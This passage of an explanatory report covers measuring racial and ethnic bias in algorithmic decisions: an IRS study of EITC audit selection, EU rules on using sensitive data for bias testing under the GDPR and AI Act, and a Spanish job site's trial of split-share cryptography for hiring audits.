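If the covariances have opposite signs, the true gap can fall outside the bracket. For instance, if all 125 people the lender refused belonged to B, the true gap would be 25 points. The lender would be refusing 21% of B applicants in the first half and 40% in the second, so B applicants with the higher probability would be refused less often. The refusal totals would still be 85 and 40, and the auditor would still report a gap between 5.4 and 15 points.

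Testing for this requires data on people's actual race. North Carolina required voters to state their race until 1993 and has made the question optional since. Treasury economists, working separately from the main analysis, matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to the state's voter rolls. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. The economists could not confirm that both were positive for people who did not claim the credit, so the 0.18 points in the table may not be an upper limit. Only 47% of the records matched, and matched voters may differ from other taxpayers in ways that reweighting cannot correct. But voter data from six other states gave similar results.

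### What the model was built to find

The gap might have been easier to defend if Black claimants had underpaid more tax. To test this, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid, but ordinary audits show that only for the people the IRS chose to audit. The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year and checks almost every line of their returns. The researchers pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014.

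The researchers compared EITC claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts and estimated that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpayment. They then simulated auditing the same share of claimants but ranking them by a different target. In some simulations, a model predicted the target from information available to the IRS. In others, the researchers used the true amounts from the random audits, which no real system could know in advance. The table uses weighted estimates.

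| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model is designed to detect reverses the racial disparity in audits. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits they don't qualify for, and the simulated model designed for that purpose produced almost the same audit rates as the real system. A model designed to detect unpaid tax from any source would have selected Black claimants for audit much less often than other claimants.

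Different kinds of error explain the reversal. The largest underpayments came from people who hid enough business income to seem poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Wrongly claimed children were more common on Black claimants' returns, at about 27% compared with 16% for other claimants by the weighted estimate. The rules may be partly responsible, because someone who helps support a live-in partner's child generally cannot claim that child unless the couple marry.

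Changing the target would also raise the share of EITC audits that examine returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the cost of EITC audits would rise almost tenfold. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but with a fixed number of examiners, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

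The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits would still produce a gap of 1.08 points, a little over half the actual one. Some of the remainder may come from prediction errors. For example, birth certificates for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lacked the father's name, which could make a father's valid claim look doubtful. The evidence on this point is weaker because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers had to test a substitute model. But without estimates of race, even IRS staff with full access to those methods would have seen only that the model was good at finding overclaimed credits, and they would have had no reason to ask whether that was the right target.

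### Why the IRS could not look up taxpayers' race

The Census Bureau already holds data on race for much of the population. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal, partly to prevent the government from building a central database of such information about citizens. Under the act, an agency may collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to its work, and it generally needs a person's written consent to share their record with another agency. There are exceptions for statistical research, for staff who need a record to do their jobs and for "routine" uses compatible with the reason for collecting it, but the act has no explicit exception for testing for bias. Gupta and colleagues think an agency could describe such a test as statistical research, but warn that the agency might then be unable to use the results to improve the programme.

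Separate laws protect census and tax records, and Treasury officials say these laws prevent the IRS from obtaining demographic data from the Census Bureau. The two agencies can link records for individual research projects, but each project needs a lengthy legal review. The Treasury prefers to estimate race from names and addresses, partly because this avoids the review, since no records have to move between agencies. These estimates are less accurate for mixed-race and Indigenous people.

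The IRS could instead ask for race on the tax form, but tax experts warn that some people might then stop filing, even if examiners never saw the answers. If the question were optional, many people might skip it. When the Department of Agriculture paid farmers $25 billion to offset losses from tariffs, fewer than a third of recipients stated their race.

Gupta and colleagues cite a survey of federal offices in which 47 of 79 respondents said statutes prevented them from linking data. More respondents, 66, blamed other regulations and policies, some of which agencies could presumably change themselves. In their equity plans, 21 of 25 agencies reported a lack of demographic data, but only eight committed to changing their forms and four proposed linking records. Another 13 offered at most partial or vague plans.

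Gupta and colleagues propose that Congress add an exception to the Privacy Act for bias testing and restrict the data used in it to offices that do not decide individual cases. The Treasury's tax analysts could then see census data on race, but the IRS's audit units could not. This would resolve much of the conflict if taxpayers trusted the separation, but that trust may now be harder to earn. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that protections for taxpayers' privacy have eroded and that tax administration has become more political.

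### What changed afterwards

Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told Senator Ron Wyden in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. He promised that the agency would use estimates of race only to study past audits and never to select taxpayers for audit. That September the IRS (2023) confirmed the study's general findings and announced that it would substantially reduce audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two alternative selection methods.

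It is still unclear whether these changes narrowed the gap. In September 2024 an advisory subcommittee wrote to the Treasury Department (2024) that the new risk scores were promising, but the subcommittee lacked the data to assess their effect on the disparity. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had cut EITC audits and developed two new selection models. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results from either effort, but the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

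On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2021 order requiring equity assessments, and Executive Order 14151, signed the same day, told agencies to end their equity action plans. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The CFPB's 2026 lending rule follows the same policy. Trump's orders removed the general instruction to look for disparities, but they did not repeal the Privacy Act's exceptions or forbid the IRS to estimate race.

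Political changes have interrupted this kind of measurement before. In 2016 the White House budget office approved a plan for large employers to report pay by race and sex, and in 2017 it halted the plan, partly on privacy grounds. A judge reinstated the plan in 2019, but the employment commission let it lapse after collecting one round of data, covering 2017 and 2018. Those data later showed that one employer paid Black men 51.3% less than white men.

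The IRS now has strong reasons to return to cheap audits of credit claims. It lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that errors in refundable credits rose from 21.9% of payments in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fall mainly on those two groups, but a breakdown by income cannot show whether the racial gap in audits of EITC claimants has narrowed.

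## The European Union's ban on sensitive data and its exception for bias detection

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, but no law stopped government researchers from estimating it. Companies in the European Union have less freedom because Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", which probably includes an estimate based on a surname. For years, a European employer that wanted to know whether its hiring software rejected one ethnic group more often usually had no lawful way to find out. Since 27 July 2026, an exception has allowed some of these tests. The employer can now probably check the software's decisions about real applicants, but the company that sold the software cannot use the exception to do so.

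### What the ban covers

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data on race and ethnicity, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. The EU's directives against discrimination protect six characteristics. As van Bekkum (2025) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Article 9 also covers four of them: ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. It does not cover age and gender, so a company can compare its results for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

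*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) cites an interpretation of such bans as "preventive protection against discrimination". An employer that never learns an applicant's religion cannot deliberately reject them for it. But other data can carry the same information, as in lending.

Van Bekkum gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. The system considers only the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could correlate with ethnicity, alone or in combination, and the agency cannot test for that without knowing some students' ethnicity. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not help, since they describe everyone in an area and not just students with grants. The example comes from a real audit of the Dutch education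 agency. The auditors lacked sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not specifically protect.

### Exceptions that rarely fit an audit

Article 9 has ten exceptions. Some have nothing to do with audits, such as the one for protecting the life of someone who cannot consent. Six might seem to help an employer that wants to test its hiring software for ethnic bias.

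- *Employment law.* An employer may use sensitive data to meet its obligations under employment law, if EU or national law or a collective agreement authorises this. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that did so for removing bias from AI.
- *Statistics and research.* The GDPR is lenient towards statistics in other respects, but this exception also depends on a specific EU or national law.
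- *Substantial public interest.* Fighting discrimination qualifies as a public interest, but here too a law must authorise the use of the data.
- *Legal claims.* An employer facing a lawsuit could use sensitive data to defend itself. A routine audit happens before anyone has sued, so this exception would be hard to stretch that far.
- *Data that people have made public.* Some applicants mention their religion or ethnicity on public profiles, but they are unlikely to be typical of all applicants.
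- *Explicit consent.* This exception does not depend on any further law, so in principle the employer could just ask.

### Why a job applicant's consent is seldom free

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, meaning they have a real choice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers free consent unlikely when the organisation asking for it has power over the person. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that hiring is a clear case, because applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances.

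An applicant asked about ethnicity on a form cannot tell who will see the answer or whether leaving it blank will look uncooperative. The applicant also cannot check whether the employer keeps the answers from its recruiters. Consent given under that pressure is usually invalid, even if the employer does keep them from recruiters. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that valid consent would be close to impossible to obtain in many cases. One of the two and his colleagues try to reduce the pressure by having an independent third party ask applicants after they learn the outcome.

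Relying on consent can also bias the sample, because people must be free to refuse and the audit covers only those who agree. If applicants who expect discrimination are the most reluctant to share their ethnicity, the sample will underrepresent the people the audit is meant to protect.

### The arguments over a new exception

In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius published a paper on whether the EU should add an exception for testing AI systems. They found the question hard, and their opinion kept shifting during the year they worked on it. One of them would sometimes call the other to say that the risks were too high after all.

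The main argument for an exception is that an organisation could find discrimination it would otherwise miss. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in US law. Without an exception, a company has to avoid discrimination it may be unable to detect. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the app's developer could, and had to, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but no exception let the developer use the sensitive data it needed. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that testing could also increase consumers' trust in AI systems.

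Several arguments against an exception concern the data. People may feel uneasy about a company storing their ethnicity or sexual preferences, even if the company protects the data well. Hackers may steal the data, and someone may later find a harmful use for it. Data held for testing is also easy to neglect, as the breach of Digi's leftover test database showed. A company could collect large amounts of sensitive data for other reasons and claim that it was only auditing its AI, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

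Another objection is that measuring bias does not remove it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the techniques for removing bias to be at an early stage. The dating app recommended people according to the likes of similar users, and it was unclear whether the bias came from the algorithm or from the mix of people who had joined. If it came from the mix of users, advertising to people of other ethnicities might have reduced it more than any change to the data. But this seems a weak reason to forbid measurement. The IRS changed how it selected tax returns only after researchers had estimated the racial gap, although nobody has yet shown that the gap narrowed. The objection is a better reason to limit an exception to organisations that intend to act on what they find.

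The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, and it depends on the safeguards. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested, for example, that privacy regulators could supervise how companies store and use the data. They concluded that whether to allow an exception was a political choice.

### Article 10(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. It relied on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, which requires a basis in law, and Article 10(5) provided that basis.

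A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. *High-risk* systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not dating apps.

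Article 10(5) allowed providers to use sensitive data only as far as was "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets this phrase using two rulings of the Court of Justice. In 2010 the court held that a measure was unnecessary because less intrusive ones would still have been effective. In 2014 it faulted an EU law on data retention for lacking precise limits. A provider should therefore decide exactly which bias it is looking for, use a sample if it does not need the full dataset, and keep the data for as short a time as possible.

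The size of that sample depends on the gap the provider wants to be able to detect. For a random sample, a standard approximation is:

N = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ s + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − s) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, s is the smaller group's share of applicants, p₁ is the rate at which the software rejects that group, and p₂ is the rate at which it rejects everyone else. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, and the software rejects 60% of them and 50% of the others. The provider would need to know the ethnicity of about 4,000 people, or about 16,400 if the software rejected 55% of the smaller group instead of 60%. A provider that keeps its sample small to look careful may miss a real gap.

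The provider also had to meet six conditions:

- *Other data will not do.* The provider had to show that it could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum notes that a provider needs a representative sample of real data to create them, and may need the exception for that step. Anonymised counts can be enough for a simple comparison, but somebody has to know each person's ethnicity to count them.
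- *Limits on reuse.* The provider had to restrict reuse by technical means and protect the data with state-of-the-art measures. These include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- *Controlled access.* Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality could see the data, and the provider had to document their access.
- *No sharing.* No other party could receive or access the data. Van Bekkum thinks this rules out data-sharing platforms but may still allow a provider to receive anonymised data from, say, a national statistics office.
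- *Deletion.* The provider had to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first.
- *Written reasons.* The provider had to record why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions address many of the concerns about storage and reuse, but the exception left large gaps. A Greek company that rents hiring software to a Dutch employer may know little about Dutch applicants, and Article 10(5) did not allow the employer to run its own test. The act also did not specify which biases a provider had to look for or how it should correct them.

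### Who can use Article 4a

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it six days earlier and inserted a new Article 4a.

The first paragraph of Article 4a gives providers of high-risk systems the same exception as before, with the same six conditions. The second extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Dutch employer and the dating app can now use it if they show that sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also meet all six conditions, which include considering synthetic or anonymised data first.

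The second paragraph creates no duty to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their datasets for bias, but the Omnibus postponed this duty. For hiring and the other listed uses, it now starts on 2 December 2027, 16 months after Article 4a came into force. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could keep using an old hiring tool for years without anyone having to check it under this rule.

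The ban on sharing also limits what the wider exception can achieve. The employer knows who applied and the provider understands the model, but neither may share applicants' ethnicity with the other. The employer can presumably share each group's rejection rate if the groups are large enough that the rates do not identify anyone. If the rates differ, the provider has to look for the cause without the records used to calculate them.

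A company that meets every condition of Article 4a still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for any personal data. Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires them to examine their datasets. A private employer has no such obligation under Article 4a, so it would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests". It would then have to inform applicants and let them object. Van Bekkum warned that if too many people object, the data may no longer be representative.

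An employer with a legal basis still has to obtain the data. Article 4a means the employer does not need to rely on consent as an exception to the ban, but it does not require applicants to answer a question about their ethnicity, and many may leave it blank.

Article 4a is separate from a proposal to amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the proposal would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a concerns the deliberate use of such data to find bias. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the wider package was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

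### What the privacy regulators asked for

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave their opinion on the Commission's proposal in January 2026. They supported extending the exception but wanted tighter limits. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists four requests about Article 4a.

Their first request was to restore "strictly necessary", which the Commission had proposed replacing with "necessary". They got this in full, as the final text uses the stricter wording for everyone who relies on the exception.

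The EDPB and EDPS (2026) also wanted to restrict the exception to cases where the risk of harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text covers only biases likely to have one of the listed effects, but it sets no threshold for how serious the effect must be. A bias that would probably lead to minor but illegal discrimination appears to qualify.

Third, the regulators asked for specific examples of systems that are not high-risk but still justify the use of sensitive data. The final text gives one example, in an explanatory recital, of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. That example gives little guidance to developers of dating apps or online shops.

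Finally, they asked for confirmation that data protection authorities would remain the main supervisors of this use of sensitive data. Neither Article 4a nor the recital that explains it names a supervisor. The GDPR still applies, so those authorities presumably keep their powers, but a company may also have to answer to an AI regulator.

The EDPB and EDPS were also concerned about delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The final text delays them anyway.

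### Whether the exception covers decisions after release

Bias can appear after a system goes into use, for example because applicants differ from the people in the training data. He et al. argued in February 2026 that the proposed exception would not help find such bias, since it covered only the datasets used to train, validate and test a system. The final text keeps this limit for providers of high-risk systems, but probably not for others.

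The first paragraph of Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for the bias checks in Article 10(2), which concern training, validation and testing datasets. The amended act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, defines testing data as data used to confirm a system's performance before it goes on the market or into service. "Testing" therefore does not include checks on a system in use. The Omnibus also amended the rules on the quality of development data to refer to the first paragraph of Article 4a, which supports the same reading.

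The second paragraph describes the biases in nearly the same words as Article 10(2) but does not mention datasets. It applies to deployers, many of whom have never seen the training data and can only examine the system's decisions. The recital says that bias can result from what deployers do, and its example of scoring permit applications concerns a tool in use. If the paragraph covered only development data, it would be useless to most of the deployers it applies to.

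The wider reading fits the text better, because the second paragraph defines its own purpose and takes only "conditions and safeguards" from the first. The narrower reading has some support in the recital, which states that the extended exception has the same "limitations, conditions and safeguards" as Article 10(5), and the restriction to datasets was one of those limitations. Courts also tend to interpret exceptions to the GDPR's ban narrowly. No court has ruled on the question.

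| | High-risk system | Any other AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Development datasets only | Probably decisions after release too |
| Deployer | Probably decisions after release too | Probably decisions after release too |

Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor their systems after release, and He and colleagues say this should include checking for discriminatory outputs. Yet providers are the only ones who cannot use the exception for this monitoring. Deployers probably can, but Article 4a does not oblige them to. A hiring software company must therefore either rely on its customers to run the tests or find another exception itself, such as consent given to an independent third party. It has two partial workarounds. If it uses the software to hire its own staff, it is also a deployer. And if it trains a new version on past decisions, those decisions become training data,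 which it may examine for bias.

Deployers should still be careful about how often they test. An early draft of the AI Act allowed the use of sensitive data for "bias monitoring, detection and correction". Van Bekkum believes lawmakers dropped "monitoring" to stop companies from using sensitive data continuously. They did not restore it in Article 4a. An employer that tests its software every spring and then deletes the data takes less legal risk than one that keeps applicants' ethnicity on file to update a daily chart.

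### Deleting the data and auditing again next year

Under Article 4a, a company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. It is not obvious when a bias counts as corrected. A company that changes its software and deletes the data the same day cannot check whether the change worked. A company could reasonably treat a bias as corrected only after a second test confirms that the change worked, but it should then set a retention period long enough to include that test. If the first test finds no bias, the company must delete the data when it no longer needs them for the test.

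An employer that audits its hiring software every year must therefore obtain the ethnicity of a new set of applicants each time. It must also reconsider whether other data would do and record again why it needs sensitive data. Van Bekkum notes that a company may create synthetic or anonymised data before it deletes the originals. Synthetic data based on last year's applicants could help to test a new version of the software, but it cannot show how the software treated this year's real applicants.

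The employer can also keep anonymous totals, such as how many people from each group applied and how many the software rejected. It can use these to compare rejection rates from year to year, but it may not be able to tell why a rate changed. Suppose 1,000 people from one ethnic group apply each year, and the software always rejects 10% of those who apply for warehouse jobs and 60% of those who apply for office jobs. In the first year, 800 apply for warehouse jobs and 200 for office jobs, so the software rejects 200 people, or 20%. In the second year, 500 apply for each, and it rejects 350, or 35%. The software has not changed, but an employer that kept only the overall totals could easily conclude that it had become more biased.

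The employer could avoid this mistake by splitting the totals by type of job before deleting the data, but it would have to think of that in the first year. Finer splits also create smaller groups, and a total that covers only two or three people may identify them. That total would no longer be anonymous, so the employer would have to delete it too.

Deletion also makes late complaints harder to investigate. If a rejected applicant challenged the software three years after an audit, the employer could still produce the audit's totals and its written reasons for using sensitive data, but nobody could check whether it had recorded people's ethnicity correctly or repeat the comparison with a different measure.

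## A Spanish job site's test of a trusted third party

An employer that needs applicants' ethnicity for an audit could let an independent body ask for it and keep the answers. In 2017, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that trusted third parties store the data needed to find discrimination in an AI system and help correct it, according to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*. The British government later explored similar "data intermediaries", partly because many organisations were reluctant or unable to get demographic data themselves, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022).

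A third party brings its own risks. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, point out that people would still have to reveal their ethnicity or religion to somebody, and that even those who trusted the third party might worry about hackers. The company would also have to show the third party its model, which it may regard as a trade secret. *Blind Justice* proposes splitting each person's answer between the company and a regulator, so that neither can read it, and having the two calculate the results together. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation.

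FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring algorithms, adapted the idea for job applicants. InfoJobs, the leading job board in Spain, then tested the calculations on its own records. They worked, but no outside body took part and no applicant had to disclose anything new, so the trial could not show whether applicants would trust the arrangement.

### How an answer becomes two shares

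Under FINDHR's protocol, applicants first learn whether they got the job. They then get a link to a web page run by the third party, which receives a code that identifies the application without naming the applicant. The page asks about sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, and applicants can decline to answer.

The timing and the separate website are meant to make consent freer than if the employer asked. Keita (2025), in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*, reports that Nina Baranowska, who led the work on the protocol, thought it needed more support from policymakers. FINDHR designed the protocol before Article 4a took effect, but companies that sell hiring software still cannot use Article 4a's exception to check a system in use.

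Suppose that an applicant belongs to an ethnic group with the code 3. The third party's computer picks a random number, such as 17, to use as a mask, and creates two shares:

- The company receives 3 + 17 = 20.
- The third party keeps −17.

The third party then deletes the original answer. The two shares add up to 3, but neither party can work out the total from its own share.

Ordinary arithmetic would leak some information. If the codes ran from 1 to 5 and the masks from 0 to 99, a share of 104 could only come from code 5, and a share of 1 could only come from code 1. Real systems therefore use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 100, 104 becomes 4 and −17 becomes 83. The company still holds 20, and 20 + 83 = 103, which wraps to 3. Every share from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever the code, so one share alone reveals nothing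 about the code. Kilbertus and colleagues wrapped their numbers at 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

If an applicant declines to answer, the third party records −1 and splits that number in the same way. With a mask of 17, the company receives 16, which looks like any other share. Without these dummy shares, the company could tell from the missing shares who had declined, and applicants might feel pressured to answer. The joint calculation later excludes the dummies.

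FINDHR's design requires more trust than the one by Kilbertus and colleagues. In the Kilbertus design, people split their own answers, which a web browser could do for them, so nobody else sees the originals. FINDHR's third party briefly sees the answers, and applicants have to trust it to delete them.

### Counting people without identifying them

The table gives a simplified example of how two parties can count people together. Each applicant's hidden number is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The three applicants have masks of 17, 60 and 45, and all shares and totals wrap around to 0 at 100.

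| | Hidden number | Company's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 1 | 18 | 83 |
| Second applicant | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Third applicant | 1 | 46 | 55 |
| Total | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each party adds up its own column, and they combine only the totals. Since 24 + 78 = 102, which wraps to 2, they learn that two of the three applicants belong to the group but not which two. They then repeat the sum for only the applicants who got an interview, which gives them the other number they need to calculate the group's interview rate.

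The real calculation takes more steps because each pair of shares hides a code from a list rather than a 1 or a 0. The two computers have to exchange masked messages to test whether each hidden code matches the group they are counting, without revealing the answer to either one.

This hides the individual answers, but the total can still reveal some of them. If all three applicants had belonged to the group, the company would have learned each one's ethnicity from the total of 3. The company might also work out a new applicant's answer by comparing the totals from before and after that person responded. A minimum group size would prevent the first kind of leak, and less frequent updates would make the second less likely.

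Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a different use, in which a regulator certifies a model without seeing how it works. The regulator and the company jointly check whether the approval rate of the less successful group is at least a set percentage of the other group's. The imaginary lender that approved 76% of group A and 40% of group B would score 53%, and would fail if the requirement were 80%. On five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, the check took less than a second on a laptop.

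A dishonest company could pass this check and then use a different model. To make that riskier, the regulator keeps a short code calculated from the certified model, which does not reveal how the model works. Someone who is refused a loan can ask the regulator to check whether the certified model would also have refused them. This reveals a switch only if someone complains and the two models give different results for that person. FINDHR's protocol avoids the problem by measuring real decisions, but it relies on the company to supply an honest record of them.

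### What InfoJobs ran

InfoJobs applied the method to data from January to June 2024, which covered 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 job offers. The calculations took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is fast enough to repeat every day. In a separate test on simulated applicants, FINDHR's researchers found that the joint calculation matched an ordinary one to within about a billionth.

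A data scientist spent about five months building the system, with help from colleagues. Most of the work went into combining records from several databases, calculating results in advance so that the dashboard would run quickly, and redesigning the dashboard so that people could understand it, and had little to do with cryptography. FINDHR has published the monitoring code as open-source software, so another company would not have to write its own.

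The dashboard showed several measures for each job offer, job title and company, including a group's share of the applicants. In the researchers' example, women made up 39.39% of the applicants for one job, compared with 43.30% across the site but only 35.09% for similar jobs. A recruiter who saw only the site-wide average might wrongly conclude that the advertisement was putting women off.

Another measure, *exposure*, reflects the fact that recruiters look more often at candidates near the top of a list:

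exposure of a group = attention given to the group's members ÷ attention given to all candidates

Suppose the attention a candidate receives is 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1). Four candidates would then receive 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, for a total of 2.56. If the two women among them ranked third and fourth, they would receive 0.93 ÷ 2.56, or 36% of the attention, despite making up half the list.

The dashboard also compared how often qualified people from different groups succeeded. InfoJobs could not assess every candidate's qualifications by hand for thousands of jobs, so the practical alternative is to treat candidates as qualified if the algorithm gives them a high matching score. But if the algorithm underrates older candidates, the comparison will leave out some who are qualified.

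InfoJobs found the results harder to interpret than to calculate. Sales staff, developers and clients had to make sense of several groups and measures at once. EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold, so nobody could say how large a gap should trigger an alert, which limited the system's use for automatic warnings. FINDHR's researchers suggest treating a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

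The trial had two larger limitations. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself by creating two separate sets of encrypted shares from data it already held. It also used only age and gender, which some users had entered on the site and which are not special-category data. The trial therefore tested the calculations at full scale but not the consent page or the separation between the two parties. It could not detect discrimination by ethnicity, religion or disability.

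Even the age comparison was crude, because InfoJobs divided candidates into those under 27, those aged 27 to 37 and those over 37. Good results for 40-year-olds could hide much worse results for 60-year-olds in the same group.

Maddii (2025), in *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline*, reports from a panel discussion that clients, especially large companies with diversity officers, were keen to be able to measure fairness. Anna Via, who leads InfoJobs's work on AI, warned against waiting for a perfect system before acting. Asia Biega, one of FINDHR's lead researchers, was more cautious about the cryptography. She thought the protocol looked clear on paper but was hard enough to implement that a company might prefer another solution.

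### Would applicants answer?

A companion survey, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026), asked job seekers what would make them more willing to share sensitive data for this kind of monitoring. The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 responses. They added 300 participants who were not white because the first round of recruitment produced a mostly white sample. About three-quarters of the final sample had a university education.

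Participants read an illustrated explanation of biased hiring systems and split storage, and had to answer three questions about it correctly before they could continue. They then chose five times between two versions of a monitoring scheme, with the option of choosing neither. The versions differed in seven features, including payment, the body storing the data and the purpose of the monitoring. Afterwards, participants ranked the features directly and rated each option.

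The researchers estimated from the choices how much each option appealed to people, and then calculated:

importance of a feature = (appeal of its best option − appeal of its worst option) ÷ the sum of these differences for all seven features

By this measure, payment was the most important feature, at 23.6%, followed by where the data would be stored, at 20.3%. When participants ranked the features directly, payment came last, at 7.8%, and the method of privacy protection came first, at 19.1%. People may not like to admit that money matters to them, or may not realise how much it does. The first measure also depends on the options offered. Payments ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, and a larger range would probably have made payment look even more important.

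The ratings below run from 0% for "least acceptable" to 100% for "most acceptable".

| Option | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No payment | 40.3% |
| $1 gift card | 58.9% |
| $5 gift card | 79.9% |
| A research centre stores the data | 76.9% |
| A non-profit organisation stores the data | 72.8% |
| A specialised company stores the data | 56.7% |
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76.2% |
| The same, with the data also split between parties | 86.5% |

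These figures are average ratings of acceptability, not predictions of how many people would answer. A rating of 50% is neutral, so 40.3% means that participants found answering without payment slightly unacceptable on average. Participants were also making hypothetical choices on a website that pays people to complete surveys, and may have cared more about payment than other applicants would.

Still, the results give some support to splitting the data, which raised the average rating by about ten points. They also suggest that asking people for less information does not always make them more willing to share it. Participants preferred a scheme that collected demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications to one that collected only demographic data. The researchers suspect that participants thought the extra information would do more to make hiring fair.

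Participants who were not white were more accepting of weaker protection. They rated anonymisation and encryption alone at 80.2% on average, compared with 73.6% among white participants. This slightly eases the fear that minorities would be the most reluctant to answer, although agreeing to a hypothetical scheme is much easier than naming one's ethnicity after a rejection.

FINDHR has also sought real data through its partner AlgorithmWatch, which invited the public to donate anonymised CVs and answer optional questions on sensitive subjects to help prevent discrimination in hiring. According to Maddii, the project used donated CVs to create about 2,000 artificial ones for testing hiring systems before release. But people who respond to an appeal against discrimination may be quite unlike the average applicant.

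### Too few answers

Even if the people who answer are typical of their group, a small number of them will give an imprecise result. For a simple random sample, the usual approximation is:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

p is the measured rate and n is the number of people in the group who answered. If 40 people answer and 20% of them got an interview, the margin is 12.4 percentage points, so the group's true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 32%. With 4,000 answers, the margin falls to 1.2 points. Comparing two groups adds uncertainty. If each group had 40 answers and a rate of 20%, the margin for the gap between them would be 17.5 points.

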